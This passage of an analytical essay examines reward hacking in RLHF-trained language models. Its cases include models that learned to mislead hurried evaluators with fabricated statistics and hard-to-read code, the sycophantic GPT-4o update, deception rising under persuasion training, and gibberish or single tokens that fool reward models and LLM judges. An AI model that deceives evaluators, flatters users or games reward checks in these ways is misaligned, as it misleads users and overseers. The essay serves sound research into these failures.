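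If the raters cannot check the answers, they react to the hedge itself, so it changes the score by the same amount, d, whatever p is. Hedging then raises the score of every answer if d is positive and lowers it if d is negative. Real raters fall between these cases, since they can check some answers but not others.

This is close to Russell's observation about unconstrained variables, but the variable that goes to an extreme is how often the model hedges. A single hedged answer or flat statement is unremarkable. The behavior looks abnormal only across many answers, when a model attaches the same disclaimer to everything or never admits doubt.

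The KL penalty restrains these two habits unequally. If the reference model hedges in one answer out of five, a policy that stops hedging but otherwise writes as before adds ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, to the KL term. A policy that always hedges adds ln 5, or 1.61. When β is 0.1, the deductions are 0.02 and 0.16 points. Because the penalty for dropping an occasional habit is much smaller than the penalty for making it universal, a reward model that scores hedged answers even slightly lower can remove most hedges.

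### Convincing evaluators who are short of time

A policy can learn to make a wrong answer look right by arguing for it, as well as through tone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether training causes this when nobody intends it. They call the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended".

Their first task used QuALITY, reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. The second task was solving programming problems from the APPS benchmark. The reward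 was a coded check of whether the program passed the problem's two simplest tests. They chose this check because the human evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students with Python experience. They had 3 minutes to judge each reading answer, with access to the passage, and 10 minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct judgements and did not tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The last column of the table covers questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

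| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. Evaluators were still making an effort after RLHF, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after it, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

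Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or made up irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its fabrications more convincing. One evaluator cited its made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluators' first test.

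As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the model with the true labels as the reward. Correctness rose, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the persuasive errors.

### Bugs in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally meant to build on this work. When they ran the code, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They traced this to the inputs. The code cut each story to 482 tokens before it reached the policy. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story and scored only the question, the two options and the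 argument.

With those inputs, the policy could seldom find the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, so almost the only way to raise the score was to make the argument sound better.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer inputs, had it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had gone from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but truncated the inputs again, accuracy stayed near chance, and the original pattern of a rising score with falling accuracy did not return. Missing text therefore explains most of the difference in what the policy learned, but other changes, such as the newer model, were enough to stop accuracy from falling.

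They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They still find the general risk plausible and accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long inputs. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned either choice, and that the human judges in the earlier work it drew on had other sources of information.

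The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. A reward model that can't see the story does resemble a hurried rater, but hiding most of the story from the policy has nothing to do with weak supervision and leaves the policy unable to work out the right answer. The table's reading results are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They are more useful for understanding questions that a model cannot answer and a judge cannot check, where training taught the model to write arguments that also convinced people who had the passage in front of them.

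The programming result is less affected. By one count, roughly 30% of the problem descriptions were cut there too, and a 384-token limit on outputs may have favoured dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But the policy in that experiment exploited two coded tests, so the result shows that a gap in a coded check can also fool people, but not that a learned reward model would have the same gap.

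### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear. According to Wen and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people approve flawed answers that flatter their views, and that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. By Wen and colleagues' account, however, the study's experiment on misleading people used a prompt that told the model to deceive them.

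The clearest case in a released product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

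OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

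An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change could do this. Suppose that making an answer slightly more agreeable lowers the main signal by 2 points and raises the thumbs signal by 3. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs signal a weight of 0.3, the overall reward falls by 0.5 points. With equal weights, it rises by 0.5. Training then favors more agreement instead of less, even though the preferences of the people giving feedback haven't changed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed.

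The update also passed checks that would have caught a more obviously strange exploit. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and real users in small tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. User approval cannot rule out that a reward model has learned its raters' biases, and here the users who approved the answers were often the people being flattered.

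Chandna and colleagues consider it established that optimizing for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but they are less sure about standard RLHF with paid annotators. The two may differ because an annotator usually judges an answer to somebody else's question, so any flattery in it is aimed at another person.

### Selling to a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou at Stanford gave language models tasks where persuasion is the stated aim. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing.

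For each product in these experiments, a model wrote two sales pitches, and GPT-4o-mini, prompted to play 20 different customers, picked the one it preferred in each role. In the simpler training method, El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the pitches that won a majority. In the other, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated customers thought of the two pitches. GPT-4o then checked the pitches for misrepresentation by comparing them with the product descriptions. Both the customers and the honesty judge were therefore prompted models, not reward models trained on human comparisons.

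The table gives the results for the sales task. The win rate is the share of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen3-8B | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | Text feedback | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
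| Llama-3.1-8B | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.60% |

The "6.3% increase in sales" means that Llama's win rate was 6.3 percentage points above 50% after training on winning pitches. Misrepresentation rose by 5.7% with that method. The 14.0% rise in deception comes from the other training method, which produced a 5.9-point gain. That rise is a relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

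Qwen's results fit the proposed trade-off poorly. Its misrepresentation rose by 57% in relative terms after training on winning pitches, but its win rate hardly changed. The connection between deception and winning looked stronger in other tasks. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of contests after text feedback, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%.

El and Zou checked part of the result with people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one from Llama trained with text feedback and one from the untrained model, and preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Real readers therefore shared the simulated audience's preferences to some extent. This does not show that the false claims attracted them, since nearly all of the pitches contained none.

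The false claims were small. One pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, while the source article said at least 78. The prompts included an instruction to remain truthful.

### What decides the direction

These cases suggest that optimization doesn't always push answers towards the same extreme of confidence, and that the direction of the exploit depends on whose judgement the reward reflects and what they were asked to judge. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to reward humility, and the model hedged. In the public datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters tended to reject hedged answers, and the reward model penalized hedging heavily. At OpenAI, adding a signal from users was probably enough to tip a model towards agreeing with them.

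However, the contrast between hedging and overconfidence does not come from a controlled comparison. The complaint about InstructGPT was that some of its answers declined to choose between possibilities, whereas Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in replies to multiple-choice questions. They found that several models leaned towards strengtheners after RLHF, including one from the same GPT-3 family as InstructGPT. A single model could plausibly hedge about what a question means and still sound too sure about a fact.

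Edge instantiation is compatible with some reward models favoring hedging and others favoring confident falsehoods, because Yudkowsky's claim is about the maximum of whatever scoring function the machine has, and different functions can have different maxima. But the difference does show that the pressure has another source than in the smiley-face example. There, a goal of maximizing the number of faces rewards making them smaller, whoever set it. Giving a good answer doesn't inherently favor either doubt or certainty. That pressure comes from the raters, and someone who had read their instructions could often have predicted its direction.

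Developers can take advantage of that, since instructions are easy to rewrite. But the earlier calculation shows that if new instructions change d from negative to positive, they replace a model that never hedges with one that always does. For hedging to raise the reward only where it is warranted, the reward has to depend on whether the answer is right, so the raters need the time and knowledge to check.

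El and Zou's social media results also raise the possibility that training sometimes settles at a moderate level of disinformation. Before training, Llama's posts contained disinformation 7.78% of the time and Qwen's 1.66%. After text feedback, the figures were 5.53% and 4.79%. With the same method and audience, Llama's rate fell and Qwen's rose, leaving them close together. This would be expected if the simulated audience liked some embellishment but did not reward more. Two models and a single pass of training are too little evidence to establish this.

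### Extreme answers or misjudged ones

A false answer that convinces its raters could count as edge instantiation on one reading of Yudkowsky's definition, which includes solutions that a person would judge not to be an instance of the goal at all. Developers wanted correct answers, but the reward favoured convincing ones, and training produced answers that were convincing but wrong.

But the definition also requires such solutions to lie at an extreme of the solution space, and these don't. A sales pitch that falsely claims a watch case is silicone differs from the truthful version by only a word or two. The fabricated arguments in the reading task looked like the work of a student who hadn't done the reading. A random sample of the answers that hurried raters approve would contain many mistakes like these, so an answer doesn't have to be unusual for raters to misjudge it.

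A policy can learn to give false answers even when they score no higher than true ones. Wang and colleagues point out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score, in which case the policy learns whichever is easier to produce. The corrected reading experiment fits this account. False answers had been the easier way to get a good score, but once the policy could find the right answer and the reward model had access to the story, training for a higher score made the policy more accurate.

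The best objection is that lying removes a constraint, because a writer who can invent statistics may choose the most impressive ones instead of having to use whatever exists. If the reward ignores accuracy, Russell's argument implies that the claims will drift as far as the score allows. The experiments so far may have stopped too early to show this. El and Zou's search was very mild, since they selected between only two candidates at a time and trained for one pass through the data.

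Even so, the raters' disbelief limits how far that drift can go. A post that put the death toll at 80,000 would persuade almost nobody, so an accurate model of those raters would score it below one that said 80. Exaggeration raises the score until people stop believing it, so the highest-scoring answer falls just short of that point. That answer looks normal to the raters, and only someone who knows the subject or has time to check can see how far it is from the truth. A reward model that failed to learn where its raters' disbelief begins would not have this limit.

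## Pet words and formatting

Training can change an answer's vocabulary and layout without changing its content. A favourite metaphor or a few bold phrases are easy to add and usually harmless in any one answer, so the habit, like hedging, becomes noticeable only across many answers. The best-documented pet word is "goblin", which spread through several generations of OpenAI's models.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

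OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked OpenAI to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming, but GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and OpenAI investigated again.

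ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities. One, called Nerdy, used a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's question) describing a playful, wise mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy answer contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response.

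The cause appears to have been a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or how much higher the scores were.

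Comparing answers to the same task rules out the topic as an explanation, but not other differences in wording. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, so the reward may have been higher for playful answers in general. A stricter test would be to remove the goblin from an answer and score it again.

OpenAI does not say whether this reward came from a trained reward model or a prompted grader. It describes both on its alignment blog, where the prompted grader is a reasoning model that judges answers by a written rubric. If the Nerdy reward came from a prompted grader, the preference for creatures may have come from the grader's own biases rather than from bias learned from raters. The case would then not be an exploit of a learned reward model, although the pressure on the policy would be much the same.

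A reward can reinforce only words that the policy already produces, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the policy mentioned goblins in the first place. Plausibly, a word that starts out slightly more common than the alternatives has more chances to earn reward, so a small early lead could determine which one becomes the pet word.

### From one personality to the rest

Training applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins with and without that prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

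A change shared across contexts would produce this pattern. A language model gives every next token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If training adds c to the score of "goblin" in every context, its probability grows by a factor of about e^c wherever the word was unlikely. Adding 1 makes the word about 2.7 times as common both with and without the Nerdy prompt, though it remains much rarer without the prompt.

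Pet words could also spread through fine-tuning data, since developers often train a model to imitate outputs from earlier models. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as pet words, but found that most uses of "frog" were relevant.

Imitation alone would roughly preserve the rate of goblin mentions in the data. For the loop to amplify them, something has to favour them on each pass. Even a modest preference can accumulate across model generations. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of outputs mention goblins and these are 1.5 times as likely as others to enter the next model's training data. The share becomes 3% after one round, 13% after five and 54% after ten.

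OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* quotes a user who said the model couldn't stop calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

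### Recreating the spread

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the goblin habit in small open models. They asked Qwen3-4B to answer 10,000 varied prompts and mention a goblin in every answer, then kept the answers that did. They fine-tuned models on those answers under various system prompts, none of which asked for goblins.

The habit's spread to other prompts depended on the prompt used in training. Qwen3-4B trained under the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. The gap was only 16.6 points when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", with goblins mentioned in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

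Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that affects its behaviour under every prompt, so a habit learned close to the default spreads widely. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default. Across four learned behaviours, habits spread less when they were learned under more distant prompts, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the distance had a weaker effect on goblins. After they trained Qwen to answer under the nerdy prompt as it would with no prompt, the 61.9-point gap shrank only to 51.3.

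Earlier training mattered more. When they trained the model under one of three persona prompts, goblins appeared in an average of 0.4% of answers under other prompts. When they first trained it to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then under the persona prompt, the figure was 68.0%. The first stage alone produced 46.4%, so the persona training added more than 20 points, though its effect had hardly spread to other prompts in a model without the habit.

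This fits OpenAI's account of the loop. Once fine-tuning data had taught the default model to mention goblins, the effect of further rewards under the Nerdy prompt could have spread more easily. But OpenAI measured proportional growth, while Zhao and colleagues measured percentage points. A rise to 0.4% looks negligible in percentage points but could be a large proportional increase for such a rare word, so even the narrow result is compatible with what OpenAI saw.

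These models learned by imitation, whereas ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins began with a reward. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems, with a flawed checker that let the model supply its own test. Under the training prompt, 49.8% of the time the model submitted a wrong solution with a test that always passed. It did this 53.6% of the time when the prompt told it not to exploit the reward. A habit learned through reinforcement learning can therefore persist even when the instructions forbid it.

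### Bold type, lists and emoji

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) have run the test for formatting that would be useful for the goblins. In *From Lists to Emojis*, they took answers containing a feature, removed it and had automated judges compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. The table shows how often the version with the feature won, counting a tie as half a win. A judge with no preference would score about 50%.

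| Judge | Type | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted model | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic | Model trained to judge | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model with several criteria | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX | Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX after debiasing | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |

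The judges consistently favored bold type, but their scores for emoji differed sharply. OffsetBias was an attempt to remove other biases from FsfairX, using data that did not target formatting. It had a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX and a stronger one for lists.

These win rates measure how often a feature raises the score, not by how much. If bold type always adds 0.01 points, the bolded answer wins every comparison between otherwise identical answers. That advantage would matter little when one answer is clearly better, but it could decide between answers of nearly equal quality.

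A reward model can learn to prefer bold type or lists from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing either one from a set of comparisons, then trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the bold version 57.5% of the time and the list version 51%. When they added enough pairs in which the bold version won to make up 0.7% of the data, the figure for bold rose to 88%. Adding the same share of pairs in which the list version won raised the figure for lists to 77.5%.

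Policies trained against these reward models used more bold type and lists. This happened with DPO on a fixed batch of answers, even when the reward model was trained on filtered data. The increase was larger when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to score, either in repeated rounds of DPO or in Proximal Policy Optimization. One round on 20,000 pairs produced about as much formatting as DPO on a fixed set of 60,000, and later rounds added more, so generating new answers seems to have mattered more than having a larger batch of old ones.

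### Readers care less than the judges

People share some of these preferences, but usually more weakly. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, winning answers used more bold type and lists than losing ones, but people did not share GPT-4's preference for emoji.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared how people and prompted language models judged answers with the same content, written either as plain prose or in markdown, which produces headings, bold type and lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred markdown by 76 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 68, Llama 3.3-70B by 40 and GPT-4o by only 10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73–97% of the time. With so few human judgements, 57% is hard to distinguish from an even split.

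Chatbot Arena provides far more votes, though users there compare answers that differ in content as well as style. The site's ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking predicts each vote only from which models wrote the answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for differences in length, headings, bold type and lists, so that a model no longer gets credit for votes that its style would predict. With this change, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect of these features.

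In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and published the size of each effect. One unit on the length scale added 0.2381 points, compared with 0.0290 for headings, 0.0201 for lists, 0.0135 for bold type and −0.0039 for emoji. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one that is one unit ahead has a win probability of 55.9% for length, 50.5% for lists and 50.3% for bold type. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking after the correction.

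Both analyses are observational, so hidden differences in answer quality could affect the figures. Still, they suggest that voters have little preference for formatting itself. If a reward model scores answers slightly higher for bold type, it may have learned a mild bias from its raters, which a policy can exploit even in answers that formatting doesn't improve.

The preference can also be removed. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalized any correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold type or number of lists. Using only the quality score reduced the win rate for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed about the same or improved.

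### Ordinary answers at an unusual rate

There is no evidence of an extreme maximum for either exploit. If OpenAI counted answers containing the word, then when it traced the goblins to the Nerdy personality, at most 1.3% of other answers could have mentioned one, even if every Nerdy answer did. The rate later rose with GPT-5.5, by an amount OpenAI's text doesn't include, but calling a software bug a gremlin is still an ordinary figure of speech. Nobody has published scores for answers with five or fifty goblins, and a reward for wise and playful mentoring might well fall with more than one.

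The evidence on formatting has the same gap. Zhang and colleagues compared answers containing a normal amount of bold type with answers containing none. Their comparison shows that some bold type is better than none, but not that more is always better. An answer entirely in bold would be strange, but it might not score highest.

The evidence that these exploits are systematic is stronger. Six of the seven judges that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured bold type, including models trained in quite different ways. The goblins also lasted through several model releases, but those releases probably shared rewards and training data, so they aren't independent runs. Someone could have predicted that a reward for playfulness would produce overused whimsical phrases, but predicting goblins would have been much harder. By contrast, someone using the argument about molecular smiley faces can predict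 that the faces will be small.

The LessWrong forum post *the goblins are the paperclips* describes the case as the cleanest evidence yet for the mechanics behind Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical machine that turns every available resource into paperclips. It argues that a narrow reward can lead to an unintended shortcut that spreads beyond the original setting, without superintelligence or strategic planning. It also points out that a change in tone or in how often a model uses a tool would be much harder to notice than a noun, which anyone can search for. OpenAI's evidence supports both points.

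The spread of goblins beyond the Nerdy personality, however, came from generalization rather than maximization. A paperclip maximizer makes paperclips everywhere because each one adds to its score. Outside the Nerdy personality, goblins added nothing to the Nerdy reward. Unless some other reward also favoured them, a policy that had found the highest-scoring behaviour would have used goblins only within that personality.

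## Adversarial strings and the search for a reward model's true maximum

Most of the exploits so far don't settle the first of the four tests, because training stops well short of the highest score the reward model could give. Researchers can also look for that score directly. If the possible answers are short enough, they can score all of them. For longer answers they have to search, and the highest score they find is only a lower limit on the maximum.

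### Every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues ran a complete search of this kind with a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. They tested nine reward models from the top 20 of RewardBench, a public benchmark and ranking of reward models, plus the best-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters.

Eight of the ten models gave their highest score to some form of the word "love". The other two gave it to "LIFE" and "freedom". People might well give any of these answers, so the top-scoring words are typical answers to the question.

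The top-scoring tokens are extreme only in how far their scores are above the average. In the 2-billion-parameter model, tokens scored −5.28 on average with a standard deviation of 1.40, so "LOVE", at 4.56, was seven standard deviations above the average. A good scoring function should also give a few tokens unusually high scores here, because very few are sensible answers and most are bits of code, word fragments or irrelevant words. An unusually high score is a sign of edge instantiation only if people would reject the answer that received it.

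Capital letters may have helped a little. The winning word was all in capitals in eight of the ten models, and the small model scored "LOVE" 0.22 points above "love". Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that 55% of raters would choose "LOVE".

Whether a reward model ranks love or freedom first seems to depend partly on what the network learned before reward training. The same developer made the model that ranked "freedom" first and the small model that ranked "LOVE" first, but built the former on Llama and the latter on Gemma. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama lean towards words about agency, while those built on Gemma lean towards words about communion, or closeness to others. The underlying language models lean the same way. This is only a tendency, since four of the six Llama-based models in the one-word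 experiment still ranked love first.

Raters' comparisons probably contain little evidence about which of these words is the better answer, so the network's ranking of them depends on its earlier training. This is inductive bias, as with Yudkowsky's smiling faces, but here the options were all reasonable answers.

### Odd answers near the top

The small model also gave 4.22 points to "sonder", slightly more than it gave "HOPE". The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid and complex as one's own. Taken at face value, its score predicts that 47% of raters would choose it over "love", although many of them would never have seen the word.

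Christian and colleagues then asked for the worst thing ever and compared the two sets of scores. Most tokens scored badly on both questions or well on only one, but a few, including "sonder", scored well on both. A word can hardly be a good answer to both questions, so the high scores for "sonder" must reflect something other than how well it fits the question, probably extrapolation error.

Non-committal answers such as "depends" and refusals such as "impossible" also scored well on both questions. They are at least tolerable replies to either one, and a policy could earn points with them whatever the user asked.

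One of the 8-billion-parameter models ranked "LOVE" first, but second was the end-of-text marker, which amounts to an empty answer. Its top 20 also included several fragments of computer code.

In a second task, Christian and colleagues had the ten models score about 7,500 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors compare pairs of things, people and concepts taken from Wikipedia. The prompt asked for the single greatest of these. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. The model discussed above produced the oddest winner, "Sports bra".

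The site's visitors ranked the universe first, while the models placed it 320th on average. This difference doesn't prove the models wrong, because the visitors didn't supply the models' training comparisons, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question. But it is hard to believe that any group of raters would prefer a sports bra to unconditional love as the greatest thing ever.

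"Sports bra" is a wrong answer but not an extreme one. It is an everyday object, and none of the other models shared the preference, so this looks more like the bad luck that Yudkowsky's second claim is meant to exclude. The same model had picked "LOVE" from a vocabulary much larger than this list of 7,500 items, so a wider search doesn't always produce a stranger result. The result also depends on which options are available.

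The models ranked references to identity groups near the bottom. Visitors to the site placed "Black people" around 203rd, while the models placed it 6,591st on average. A search for the small model's lowest-scoring short strings also turned up "Jews" as an answer for both the greatest and the worst thing ever. A policy can raise its score by avoiding words like these, so training could teach it to leave certain groups out of answers in which they belong. Christian and colleagues call this effect linguistic erasure.

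### From one token to twenty

A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token answers, 1.7 × 10^16 three-token answers and 10^108 answers of 20 tokens. Scoring all of them is infeasible, so Christian and colleagues used an optimizer for longer answers. It starts from a given string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the reward model's gradients to pick replacements that should change the score in the desired direction. The string's length stays the same. They applied the optimizer only to the 2-billion-parameter model.

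With the original prompt, the best answers of two or three tokens were "LIFE" and "LOVE" beside the asterisks that markdown uses for bold type. They scored 9.45 and 9.05, respectively. The asterisks added about 4.5 points to "LOVE", which predicts that 99% of raters would prefer the version with them, but in the Chatbot Arena votes bold type had almost no effect on which answer people chose. Some of the gain may arise because a single bare token could look like an unfinished answer, though the optimizer could have added almost anything to the word and the best answers it found used formatting.

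For longer answers, they dropped the one-word limit and asked for the best thing ever. The highest-scoring string, at 9.68, was an ungrammatical tribute to authentic love, roughly 20 tokens long, that ended with "Cheers friend!" When the optimizer started from a sentence saying that there is no objectively best thing, it reached 9.34 with a garbled statement that the matter is subjective, followed by congratulations. One of the highest-scoring answers about the worst thing ever also avoided naming anything, then described itself as a famous response that wins.

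These strings are clumsy but recognizable as answers. The optimizer found gibberish only when it searched for the lowest scores. That gibberish, a mix of programming terms and stray symbols, scored between about −16 and −17, far below anything in the one-token experiment.

This model's true maximum is probably higher than 9.68. The optimizer reached different scores from different starting points, so at least one of those searches stopped below the maximum. The best 20-token string also scored only slightly higher than the best three-token string, even though there are vastly more 20-token strings. Either the scores flatten out around this level or the optimizer got stuck, and the experiment doesn't show which.

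### Gibberish that beats good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger search for high-scoring text outside natural language and got a different result. They used reinforcement learning on the reward model's score, with no KL penalty.

Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from the same series as the reward model that Li and colleagues used in their work on length. It is one of the best available by ordinary standards. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), its developers' paper, reports an average score of 92.8 on a benchmark with easy, normal and hard parts. The model ranked first on RewardBench 2, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) still listed it as the leader in March 2026. Its failures can't be explained by the model being weak, as those of the reward models in the early length experiments perhaps can.

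Zhang and colleagues tested the results on 100 prompts, including ones on factual knowledge, creative writing and matters of opinion. They drew eight outputs for each prompt and compared each output's score with that of an answer by OpenAI's GPT-5. As a baseline, they also scored strings of 2,048 random tokens. They ran two versions of the search against each of two reward models, the second built on Qwen.

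| Text | Llama-based model: average score | Beat GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average score | Beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| First version of the search | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Second version of the search | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The Llama-based model scored all 800 outputs from the second version higher than GPT-5's answers, by an average of 26.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that a rater would pick GPT-5's answer over the gibberish about once in 260 billion comparisons.

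One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Another output scored 43.75, although it told no story and mixed fragments of several languages with repeated programming terms and punctuation. Zhang and colleagues do not report asking a panel of readers to judge the outputs, but the raters whose judgments trained the reward model would very likely have rejected this one.

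This is the clearest extrapolation error among the exploits considered so far. Yudkowsky and Hibbard had no actual network to test when they argued about molecular smiley faces. Here, a network that ranks ordinary answers very well gives its highest known scores to text that its raters would not count as an answer. A benchmark of ordinary answers would not reveal this error, because it measures accuracy only on that kind of text.

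Prompted judges have a similar weakness. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a fixed text that answered none of the questions could achieve a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that some judges accept a single colon, or a phrase that only announces a solution, as a correct answer to most questions in a test set, while others almost never do.

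### A fairer opponent for the gibberish

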